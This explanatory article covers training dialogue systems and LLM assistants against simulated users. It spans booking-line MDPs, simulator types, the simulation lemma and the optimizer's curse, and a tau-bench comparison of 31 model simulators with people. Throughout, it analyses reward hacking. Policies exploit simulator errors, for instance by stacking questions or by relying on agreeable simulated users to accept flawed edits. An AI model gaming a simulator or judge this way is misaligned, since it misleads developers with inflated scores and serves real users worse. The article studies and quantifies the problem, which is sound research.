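# Training AI against simulated people: what dialogue systems show about reward hacking of learned human models

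## How a system is trained against a simulated user

A simulated user, also called a user simulator, is a program that plays the user's side of an interaction with a computer system. Developers use simulated users mainly to build dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people in speech or text, such as telephone booking lines in the 1990s and 2000s and assistants based on large language models today. Before people use the dialogue system, it holds thousands of practice conversations with the simulated user. A scoring rule grades each conversation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to favour behaviour that scored well.

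The obvious weakness is that a simulated user can behave differently from a real one. Since at least 2005, researchers have reported systems that learned habits that score well with the simulated user but would probably irritate or confuse a real caller. Dialogue research is therefore a fairly old source of evidence about what an AI system does when it trains against a model of how people behave or what they approve of, a question that now applies well beyond phone booking systems.

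### A restaurant booking as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Suppose a telephone system has to find a caller a restaurant and needs three pieces of information, called slots: the type of food, the area and the price range. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, showed how to describe such a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for problems that involve a sequence of linked choices.

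The *state* is the system's record of the conversation so far. If each slot can be unknown, known or confirmed, three slots give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An *action* is the system's next move, such as asking for the area, reading a value back to check it, or recommending a restaurant. The *reward* is a number the system receives after each action. A common scheme gives 20 points for a successful conversation and subtracts 1 point per turn. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) and *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) both use this scheme. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state.

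Suppose the system asks what food the caller would like, and the caller answers "Italian". The food slot changes from unknown to known. The system then asks for the area, and the caller says "north". When the system reads both answers back, the caller agrees and adds that the restaurant should be cheap, and the system names one that fits. The conversation earns 20 points for success minus one for each of the four system turns, for a total of 16. Confirming every slot separately would take seven turns and earn 13. If the policy never confirmed anything, the system might mishear "north", recommend the wrong place after three turns and score −3.

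The simplest algorithms find a good policy by keeping a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward still to come if the system takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After each exchange the algorithm corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state after the caller's answer, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If the table entry for "ask for the area" is 8, the reward for the turn is −1, the highest entry in the next state is 12, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, then the new entry is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 12) = 8.18. The system usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it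 would never learn the values of the other actions.

With a language model, the state is the whole conversation so far, the action is a complete reply, and training adjusts the model's internal weights instead of the table used in older systems. In both cases, the user affects the calculation only through s′, the state that the answer leads to, and sometimes through r. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) formally define the user as the environment's transition function in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. A developer can therefore replace the person with a program without changing the algorithm.

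### Why developers simulate

Developers train against simulated users mainly because training takes so many conversations. In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, trained policies for a flight-booking system with four slots. This gave 81 states and 256 possible system turns, or 20,736 combinations before some hand-written restrictions. The team ran 100,000 training cycles but had only 697 recorded conversations. The tourist-information system that Schatzmann and colleagues built in 2007 needed about 25,000 simulated conversations before its score levelled off. Its training also started from a random policy, so if it had been trained with real callers, the first ones would have talked to a system that acted at random. Developers also repeat training many times to tune settings, and Kreyssig and colleagues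 point out that each run with real people would require recruiting a new set of users.

Systems are trained against a simulated user rather than directly on recorded dialogues partly because there are too few recordings. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions one project with around 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states, at a time when a typical annotated collection held around a thousand dialogues. The deeper problem, which more recordings would not fix, is that they only show how users responded to what the recorded system did. If that system always asked one question at a time, the recordings contain no answer to three questions at once, and a system trained only on them cannot find out whether asking three would be better.

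A simulated user can respond to actions that no recorded system ever took. Developers first fit it to recorded conversations by supervised learning, then let the policy try such actions on it. But its answer to a new kind of question is an extrapolation, and there are no recordings to check it against.

### From pairs of acts to language models

Most of the early simulators produced dialogue acts rather than sentences. A dialogue act is a short code for what the user means, such as "inform: destination = London". The sample turns below spell out these codes in English.

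Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator, the bigram model, in 1997. It is named after the word-pair statistics used in speech recognition, but its pairs consist of a system act and the user act that follows. The model is a table of probabilities P(user act | last system act). Because it ignores everything before the last system act, the simulated user can contradict itself. In an example from the survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, the user has just given New York as its departure city, and when the system asks where it wants to go, it replies, "I'm going to New York." The probabilities can be estimated by counting pairs in recorded conversations. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young report that the inventors did not do this, and that a more constrained version from the same group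 took a few of its probabilities from data and the rest from common sense. They then fitted both models to recorded travel bookings.

Goal-based models give the simulated user a fixed list of what it wants, which addresses the New York problem. If the system mishears the departure city and tries to confirm Oslo, a simulated user with Boston in its goal can answer, "No, from Boston." Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young mapped out in advance every path a conversation could take. They wrote rules by hand for the choices that depended on the goal and used probabilities estimated from data for the rest. Olivier Pietquin kept the table of probabilities but made each one depend on the goal and on what the user had already mentioned, and he chose all the values by hand.

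The agenda-based simulator of 2007 adds a stack of pending user acts. The simulated user's goal has constraints (a bar, central, serving beer) and requests (the name, address and phone number). The program turns each of these into an act on the stack and puts a goodbye at the bottom. On every turn it takes one or more acts off the top, and the system's actions can push new ones on. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues, the system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range in the same turn. This adds two acts to the stack, the price and, above it, a correction. The user therefore says "No, beer please!" on the next turn and gives the price range on the one after.

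The team set the probabilities by hand because they wanted a simulator for cases where no data existed. Soon afterwards, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young showed in *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* how to fit them to recorded dialogues. Nobody can observe a caller's agenda, so they treated it as a hidden variable and reduced its update rule to 400 numbers that they could estimate from a modest amount of data. The hand-written version was still the dominant tool for training booking systems when Kreyssig and colleagues challenged it in 2018.

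Their own simulator is a neural network, trained on 1,609 recorded restaurant conversations, that writes the user's sentence word by word. If the system reports that there is no Eritrean restaurant in the south of town, the simulator might write "what about spanish food". The network learned what to mention and how to word it. A separate, hand-written component draws the user's goal and changes it when the system finds no match.

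Large language models let developers skip the fitting. A *role-played simulator* is a general language model instructed to act as a user, and Suh and colleagues describe it as the dominant type for training today's assistants. Their basic prompt includes the line "You are role-playing as a human USER" and a request not to be too detailed. A more elaborate version adds a persona, such as an impatient user. These simulators tend to make cooperative, well-formed requests, such as "Could you suggest a mid-priced Italian restaurant near the centre for Friday evening?"

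A *fine-tuned simulator* is a language model trained further on the user turns of real conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the person's next message, using about 130,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The resulting messages read quite differently from role-play. In the paper's sample conversation, the simulated user answers an unhelpful reply with "try something different" and a little later just pastes in an error message.

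How closely any of these simulators resembles people has to be measured, but their origin matters first because the wider question concerns *learned human models*, which are fitted to human data and stand in for people during training. Fine-tuned and neural simulators clearly qualify. Bigram, goal-based and agenda-based simulators qualify if their probabilities were fitted to human data. Pietquin's original and the 2007 agenda simulator don't qualify because they were written by hand, so their mistakes come from their programmers. Role-played simulators are harder to classify. The underlying model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but it wasn't fitted to the way users treat a dialogue system, and its later training as a helpful assistant probably made it less like those users. Results with hand-written simulators are still good evidence about what a policy does with a flawed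 model of people, though weaker evidence about the particular flaws of learned models.

### Responder and evaluator

In training, a model of people can act as a *responder*, which produces the person's next move (s′ in the formula above), and as an *evaluator*, which scores the result as a person would (r).

In the restaurant systems, only the responder imitated a person. The program had drawn the goal itself, so it could set the reward by checking mechanically whether the recommended restaurant matched. Help with an essay can't be checked this way, so Suh and colleagues had two language models score each whole conversation from 0 to 10 and used the average as the reward. The judges, unlike the assistant, were shown what the simulated user was trying to achieve. For one later test the team switched to different judges, because an assistant can also overfit to a judge's biases.

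Naous and colleagues use one model both to play the user and to judge the assistant. Before each turn, their simulator writes a hidden note on the assistant's last reply, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few other fields. The rating can serve as the reward, which cut the computation for a training run by more than half. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, inferred the ratings in the training data from the logs, so the simulator learned to rate replies from another model's inferences about people, not from users' own ratings. Merging the roles also removes a check, because a reply that exploits a quirk of the model playing the user no longer needs a good rating from a different model.

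### Overfitting, reward hacking and three claims

Overfitting means fitting the quirks of the training material so closely that results suffer on other material. Schatzmann and colleagues raised this worry about dialogue systems in 2005, asking whether a learned strategy is "truly optimal or just optimized for a particular user model". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

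*Simulator exploitation* means gaining reward from a simulator's errors in ways that would not work on people. The standard illustration is the policies trained against these simulated users, all of which opened the call by asking for all four slots at once. None of the simulated users had any tendency to balk at a long question, so long questions saved turns without any penalty. The survey of the following year includes a dialogue in which the system asks for departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat in a single question, and gets all six answers back in order. A person on the telephone would more likely answer two of them, and the speech recogniser might get one wrong.

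A policy can also fail with people without having exploited the simulator. If the simulated user never changes the area it asks for, the policy is not trained on callers who do and may handle them badly, a problem called a *coverage gap*. Exploitation and coverage gaps can both produce a *transfer gap*, a difference between the policy's result with its training simulator and its result with people on the same measure. Telling them apart requires examining the policy's behavior.

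The early warnings tended to run these things together. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, cautioned that systems trained on learned simulators easily pick up the simulators' "errors or loopholes" and count failed conversations as successes. They ran no experiment on the point, and their own simulator chose its acts by hand-written rules. When Schatzmann and colleagues wrote that the question-stacking strategies were likely to do much worse with people, that was a prediction as well, if a very plausible one. The question therefore splits into three claims, each in need of its own evidence:

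1. Policies exploit the simulated users they train against.
2. Those policies then do worse with people.
3. The same happens with learned human models in general.

A policy that exploits a simulator's error can still leave callers better off, because it may gain a few points from the error and many more from real improvements. It can also do worse with people than with its simulator and yet beat the system it replaced, and only a trial with people that includes the old system can rule that out. The classic simulators may not represent learned human models in general. Most of them drew on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings of people booking flights and restaurants, and a program could check whether the booking was right. A model trained on far more data may have fewer errors to exploit. A model that judges has a different kind of error, which a policy can exploit even if nobody's next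 move is predicted wrongly.

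## Why optimising against an imperfect model of people misleads

All three claims rest on a comparison between two numbers. J(π, H) is the average total reward that a policy π earns in conversations with humans, H, and J(π, M) is the average total it earns with M, a model of those humans. Developers want a high J(π, H), but because they train the policy only with M, they can optimise only J(π, M). The transfer gap is J(π, M) − J(π, H).

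A gap between simulated and real scores does harm when it makes the simulator rank a worse policy above a better one. If the simulator overrated every policy by five points, training would still find the best one, though that policy would do worse with real people than the developers expected.

### A booking line with two possible policies

Take a telephone booking line with the usual scoring, 20 points for success and 1 point off per turn. One policy opens with a single question that asks for all the details at once. With probability p the caller supplies them, and the call ends after two turns with 18 points. Otherwise the call fails after five turns and scores −5. On average the policy earns

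18p − 5(1 − p) = 23p − 5.

A more cautious policy asks for one item at a time. It takes six turns and succeeds with 95% of callers, simulated or real, so it earns 0.95 × 20 − 6 = 13.0.

Suppose the simulated user answers the open question in full 90% of the time, while real callers do so 30% of the time.

| Policy | J(π, M), simulator | J(π, H), people | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 15.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
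| Item by item | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 |

Training picks the open question, which is 2.7 points better in simulation. With real callers that choice costs 11.1 points per call.

Training could have chosen the better policy even if the simulator's value of p was wrong. The open question is the better policy whenever p is above 18/23, or about 0.78. If the true value had been 0.8, the simulator would have overrated the open question by 2.3 points, but training would still have chosen correctly. If it had been 0.75, training would have chosen wrongly but lost only 0.75 points. The damage depends on whether the simulated and true values fall on opposite sides of the threshold between two choices, and on how far the true value is from that threshold. A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to either.

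Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the simulated user answered in full 30% of the time and real callers did so 90% of the time, training would settle on the item-by-item policy and forgo 2.7 points. Nobody would see the loss, because that policy scores 13.0 with both the simulator and real callers. Training drops policies that score too low with the simulator and keeps those that score too high, so when a deployed policy's score is wrong, it is usually too high.

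### How a small error per turn adds up

One answer decides the outcome of the booking call, but longer conversations give a simulator more chances to go wrong. The simulation lemma limits the total effect of these errors. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved it for an algorithm that builds its own model of an unknown environment. The lemma requires the model's rewards and transition probabilities to be within a small tolerance of the true ones for every state and action. Under this strict condition, any policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in reality. To keep the difference below ε, the tolerance has to shrink roughly with the square of ε/(NTG), where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible total reward.

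Later versions of the lemma are easier to read. Let each turn's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let e be the largest share of replies, in any state, that would have to change to make the simulator's replies match people's. (In the booking example, e is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.) At each turn, up to a fraction e of conversations leave the course they would have taken with people. A conversation that goes astray after the first turn can collect the wrong reward on all T − 1 remaining turns. One that goes astray after the second can do so on T − 2, and so on. The total error is therefore at most

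e × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = e T(T − 1)/2,

which grows with roughly the square of the conversation's length. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive this form, with an extra term for errors in the reward itself, and then improve on it. The standard argument counts some conversations as going astray more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that is still on course after t turns, which is at least (1 − e)<sup>t</sup>. The table gives both limits for a simulator that gets 2% of replies wrong.

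| Turns | Largest possible total reward | Standard limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 57 |
| 200 | 200 | 398 | 151 |

Nobody can improve on this limit without further assumptions, because it is possible to construct a case that reaches it. In a telephone version of that case, the simulated caller always stays on the line and earns the system a point each turn, while the real caller has a 2% chance per turn of hanging up for good.

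The error can grow with the square of the conversation's length partly because reward is given on every turn. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a single reward between 0 and 1 given at the end, for which the simulator adds at most Te to the error, or 1 if that is smaller. In the booking scheme, the error in the 20 points for success can grow in proportion to length, and the error in the charge per turn can grow with its square. But the error can be a larger share of the reward at stake with a final score. For 20 turns and a 2% error, the limit is 40% with a final score and 19% with a reward on every turn, because errors from every turn can affect the final score.

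Errors in the reward add up more slowly than errors in the simulated person's replies. If an evaluator is off by at most r on any turn, it adds at most rT to the error in the total reward over T turns, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reward error as the less severe kind. This bound is reassuring only if r is small for every reply the policy could produce. If an evaluator scores most replies accurately but gives top marks to one kind of nonsense, r is large.

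*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) restates the lemma for dialogue with a separate error for each turn. Errors on early turns get more weight because they can affect more of the conversation. Each turn's error is averaged over the conversations that the policy under test has with real people, so the same simulator can be accurate for one policy and poor for another. A simulator fitted to recordings should be most accurate for policies that behave like the recorded system. Training for a higher score moves the policy away from that system and into conversations where nobody has checked the simulator's fit. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma with a separate term for this shift, the distance between the policy under test and the one that collected the data.

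Wang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would reject the edit and ask for a revision, but an agreeable simulated user accepts it with a compliment. Over many such conversations, the assistant learns to rely on users accepting flawed work.

Conversation fits the lemma's assumptions poorly. Kearns and Singh assume that the learner can observe the full state, but dialogue records don't show a caller's hurry, mood or half-formed plan. The lemma also requires H to be a fixed population with fixed habits, but some callers change how they talk as they get used to the system. The hardest condition to meet is that the model must be accurate for every action in every state, including actions that no recorded system took.

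Kearns and Singh's algorithm avoids that last problem. It treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times, and in its model any move out of the known states leads to a dead end with no reward. The model's estimates can therefore be too low for a policy that enters unknown states, but they can hardly be too high. Simulated users normally have no such dead end, and their guesses about questions missing from the recorded data look just like their other answers.

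### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

Training compares many policies, and picking the one with the highest score introduces a bias even if the simulator is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. If someone always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that option's estimate will on average exceed its true value, even though each estimate alone is as likely to be too high as too low.

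*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in three steps. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's true value can't exceed the best option's, so the winner's estimate is too high by at least (winner's estimate − best option's true value). The winner's estimate is also at least as high as the best option's estimate. It is therefore too high by at least (best option's estimate − best option's true value), which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased.

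Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The winner's score is then too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations among 3 candidates and 1.54 among 10. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)<sup>4</sup> for n candidates, which is 3.24 for 1,000 and about 4.9 for a million. If a simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 2 points on the booking scale, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good policies would seem about 6.5 points better than it was.

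Running more simulated calls reduces the random error in a short test, but the errors that matter here are the simulator's mistakes about each policy, which every call repeats. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the equivalent result for robots trained in physics simulators and called it simulation optimization bias. They draw the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction, at random from a distribution. The policy that does best on the sampled settings scores too high on average, even when the errors in the settings are unbiased. The expected excess never rises, and usually falls, as more settings are sampled. For a simulated user, the corresponding setting might be a caller's patience, estimated from a few hundred recordings.

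The chosen candidate's score can be inflated even when the choice is a good one. The inflation is greatest when all the candidates are equally good, and then no choice is worse than another. When the candidates differ in true value, the inflation shrinks, but a wrong choice gives a worse result. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The highest score is too high by 0.54 on average (the original paper reported 0.22 because of a faulty simulation), and the option with that score is truly the best 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

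Real training departs from this picture in two ways, with opposite effects. Similar policies share most of their errors, which weakens the curse. Choosing between two actions in each of the 27 states of the restaurant system allows 2<sup>27</sup>, or about 134 million, policies, but most of them are near-copies of others and don't count as fresh draws. A learning algorithm can strengthen the curse, because it keeps adjusting the policy in whichever direction raises the simulated score and can end up at an error so rare that random sampling would almost never find it. The figures of 1.54 and 3.24 are best taken as an illustration of the mechanism, not as a forecast for any dialogue system.

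### Telling exploitation from a coverage gap

The booking line is a case of simulator exploitation. The open question earns its extra points in simulation from callers who answer in full, but most real callers don't. One simulated call in ten also went wrong, so the policy has already dealt with callers who fail to answer, and lack of practice isn't the problem. The example assumes that the policy can do nothing to rescue those calls.

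To illustrate a coverage gap, suppose that one real caller in five changes the date halfway through, which the simulated user never does. The item-by-item policy has no experience of this, so it keeps trying to confirm the old date and fails after ten turns, scoring −10. Its average with people is then 0.8 × 13.0 + 0.2 × (−10) = 8.4, a transfer gap of 4.6 points. The other four callers in five respond to item-by-item questions just as the simulated ones did, so the policy had not learned a trick that works only on the simulator.

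Developers can't distinguish these problems by the size of the transfer gap, but logs of real calls help. They could ask 100 callers the open question and count how many answer it fully, which would be about 30, whereas the simulator predicts 90. If the problem is the coverage gap, failures would cluster after a change of date, which never occurs in the simulated calls.

Correcting the simulator and retraining gives the clearest evidence. With p set to 0.3, the policy stops asking the open question, so its original success depended on the error. With date changes added, the policy still asks item by item and learns to handle the change.

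Retraining can also show that apparent exploitation was a coverage gap. Suppose that the simulated user *always* answers the open question in full, and that the 70% of people who don't will usually give some of the details. A policy with no practice at partial answers fails on those calls. A policy trained on partial answers could ask for the missing details and finish in four turns, for 16 points. The open question would then average 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 16 = 16.6 points with people, well above the 13.0 for asking item by item. Retraining on realistic callers would therefore keep the question and add the follow-up, even though the first logs would have looked just like exploitation. The same doubt applies to the question-stacking policies of 2005, because asking for four slots at once may be a good opening for a system that can handle a reply that fills only two.

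If people can test the policy at several stages of training, comparing how its simulated score and its score with people change gives a further clue to whether the problem is over-optimisation or a coverage gap. As the booking policy shifts from separate items to the open question, its simulated score rises from 13.0 to 15.7 while its score with people drops from 13.0 to 1.9. This is over-optimisation, which researchers have measured for learned models of human judgement. With a coverage gap, the score with people more often rises too, but to a lower level. A drop in the score with people isn't a sure sign of over-optimisation, because a policy that could handle changes of date at first could lose that skill if it never needed it in training.

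### From a possible loss to an actual one

None of this mathematics proves that a particular policy will do badly with people. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that does best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most the sum of the model's errors about the two. For the booking line, that sum is 13.8 + 0, and the actual loss is 11.1. But the sum is only an upper limit, and the loss can be zero. For example, a simulator could imitate callers' greetings very badly without changing which policy is chosen. Wang and colleagues write that the simulator's error "accumulates quadratically" over a conversation, which is more than they prove. Their theorem shows only that the error grows no faster than quadratically, so it may not grow at all.

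For language models, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. The lemma depends on the probabilities of exact replies, and people can word the same request in countless ways. A simulated user's sentences may rarely match a real user's, even if the two always mean the same thing. Then e is close to 1, and the ceiling is too high to rule out almost any loss. Developers can get a smaller e by comparing dialogue acts instead of sentences, but this ignores any effect that the wording has on the policy.

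*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) comes closer to proving that something must go wrong. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. This definition is broader than simulator exploitation because it also covers a simulator that underrates the open question. The paper proves that, across the set of all policies whose behaviour may vary with the turn number, a model either matches the real ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair, except in trivial cases where every policy scores the same. A realistic simulated user will therefore almost certainly reverse some pair.

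The same paper shows that whenever a wrong model of people's replies reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function does too. The converse is false. Suppose two policies each repeat a single fixed action whatever the user replies, and the reward depends only on the action. Errors about the replies then can't change which policy scores higher, but errors in the reward can. Considering only a finite list of policies also helps less with models of replies than with reward functions. Under mild conditions, a finite list always has an imperfect but informative reward function that reverses no pair, but the paper finds that the same conditions don't guarantee such a model of replies.

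A reversed pair may still be harmless. The two policies might differ by a hundredth of a point, or both might be so poor that training never reaches them. The paper relaxes its definition to allow a tolerance, and uses Lobel and Parr's limit to work out how far ahead a policy can plan before the guarantee fails. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that simulator developers should ask both whether a response is plausible and whether a policy could exploit it to reach an unrealistically high score. Its method sets the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest difference between simulated and real value. For a simulated user, that would mean estimating J(π, H) for policies that nobody has yet tried on people.

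## Direct comparisons of simulated users with people

One way to find a simulator's errors is to keep the dialogue system fixed and change only who talks to it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 451 people and 31 language models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a common test in which a language-model agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change database records, and it must follow company policy. Normally another language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

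Three separate groups of people each worked through the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and each of the 31 models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The participants were recruited online in the United States and filled in a survey at the end. They played assigned roles, such as a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and did not need the service themselves. The team also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which participants played the part carelessly. The role-playing and filtering probably made the human sample more patient and compliant than real customers, so the true differences may be larger than the measured ones.

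### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how often simulated and human customers do certain things. If a behaviour has rate M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is

2 min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

The score is 100 when the model and people have equal rates. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. The fifth part sorts the tasks into five bands of difficulty and, in each band, compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The weighted average of these differences is subtracted from 100. The sixth part subtracts the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's from 100.

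| Part | Examples of what it measures | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Short turns, politeness, dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | Identifiers per turn, length of opening | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
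| Task outcomes | Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

The "People" column shows the agreement between the groups of participants. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Being a better assistant did not reliably make a model a better customer. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

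About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style and ratings. Some of the style measures, such as the use of dashes, probably make little difference to an agent. The formula also heavily penalises mismatches on rare behaviours. A simulator that never asks for clarification scores zero on that measure even if people ask in only 0.8% of their turns. The index summarises resemblance reasonably well, but it does not measure how much a policy could gain from a simulator's errors.

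### Customers who make the job easier

The individual behaviours are more informative. Among people's turns, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and said it did not remember the order number. It finished in 3 turns, while the person took 8.

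Simulated customers were also easier to deal with when something went wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer, proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its turns, against 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the person twice wrote "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and moved on to adding bags. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all turns, not only those that followed an error, so they are a rough guide to how customers react to mistakes.

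The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The 77.8% figure is probably a little inflated because it is the highest of 31 results, but the success rate was above 63.6% with most of the general-purpose models. Agents may succeed even more often when newer models play the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers, compared with 63.6% with people. However, it lists GPT-5.5 as the agent, and its human figure is identical to Zhou and colleagues' result with GPT-5.2. If that figure was reused, part of the difference comes from a stronger agent.

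The study did not train a policy, and GPT-5.2 had not been trained on any of the 31 simulators, so the results show errors that a policy could exploit but don't show a policy exploiting them. An agent trained with GPT-4o customers might learn to ask for every detail in one message, much like the flight-booking policies that asked for four slots at once. It might also learn habits that work just as well with people. A study with one agent cannot show which would happen, because it cannot show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the simulators stayed largely the same, but no people talked to that agent.

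### Simulated customers as judges

The survey tests simulated users as evaluators. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was completed.

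This leniency is uneven, so unlike uniform leniency, it could change which policy training selects. An agent trained on these ratings would gain little from sounding less robotic, because its ratings for that are already high.

The automatic reward did not agree with people either. People judged 70.6% of the interactions it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were thus about as likely to approve of an interaction when the reward was 0 as when it was 1.

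The people may sometimes have been wrong. A customer in a chat window cannot see the database and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. The reward also has flaws. It can count an acceptable solution as a failure if its designers did not foresee it, and it gives full marks for correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids, which the customer may not consider a success. Other researchers have also found faulty tasks and rewards in τ-bench. The success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% are based on this reward, so they measure whether the agent made the expected changes to the database and are only weak evidence of whether customers were satisfied.

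### Prompts and fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator with a persona prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Share of turns | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
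| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Contains a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness moved towards the human rate, but uncertainty overshot it, and emotion became rarer even though the prompt asked for frustration. The average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. Only one prompt was tested on one model, so a better prompt may exist, but the result shows that correcting one behaviour can make another less human-like.

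Fine-tuning on real conversations is the other obvious remedy, but the four fine-tuned models in the comparison did poorly, with indices from 46.9 to 67.2. One of them was UserLM-8B, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained on the user turns of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. In their own tests, reported in *Flipping the Dialogue*, it resembled people far more closely than GPT-4o did. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, against 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The larger UserLM also beat the smaller one on all six tests, whereas larger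 role-playing models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

On τ-bench, UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. In some conversations, fine-tuned simulators, including UserLM-8B, were meant to play the customer but began by introducing themselves as customer service agents. The agent succeeded less often with all four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions rather than to realism. UserLM-8B's training fits that explanation, since it learned to work from a one-line summary of what the user wanted, whereas a τ-bench role can include an order number, a preferred product and two fallback choices.

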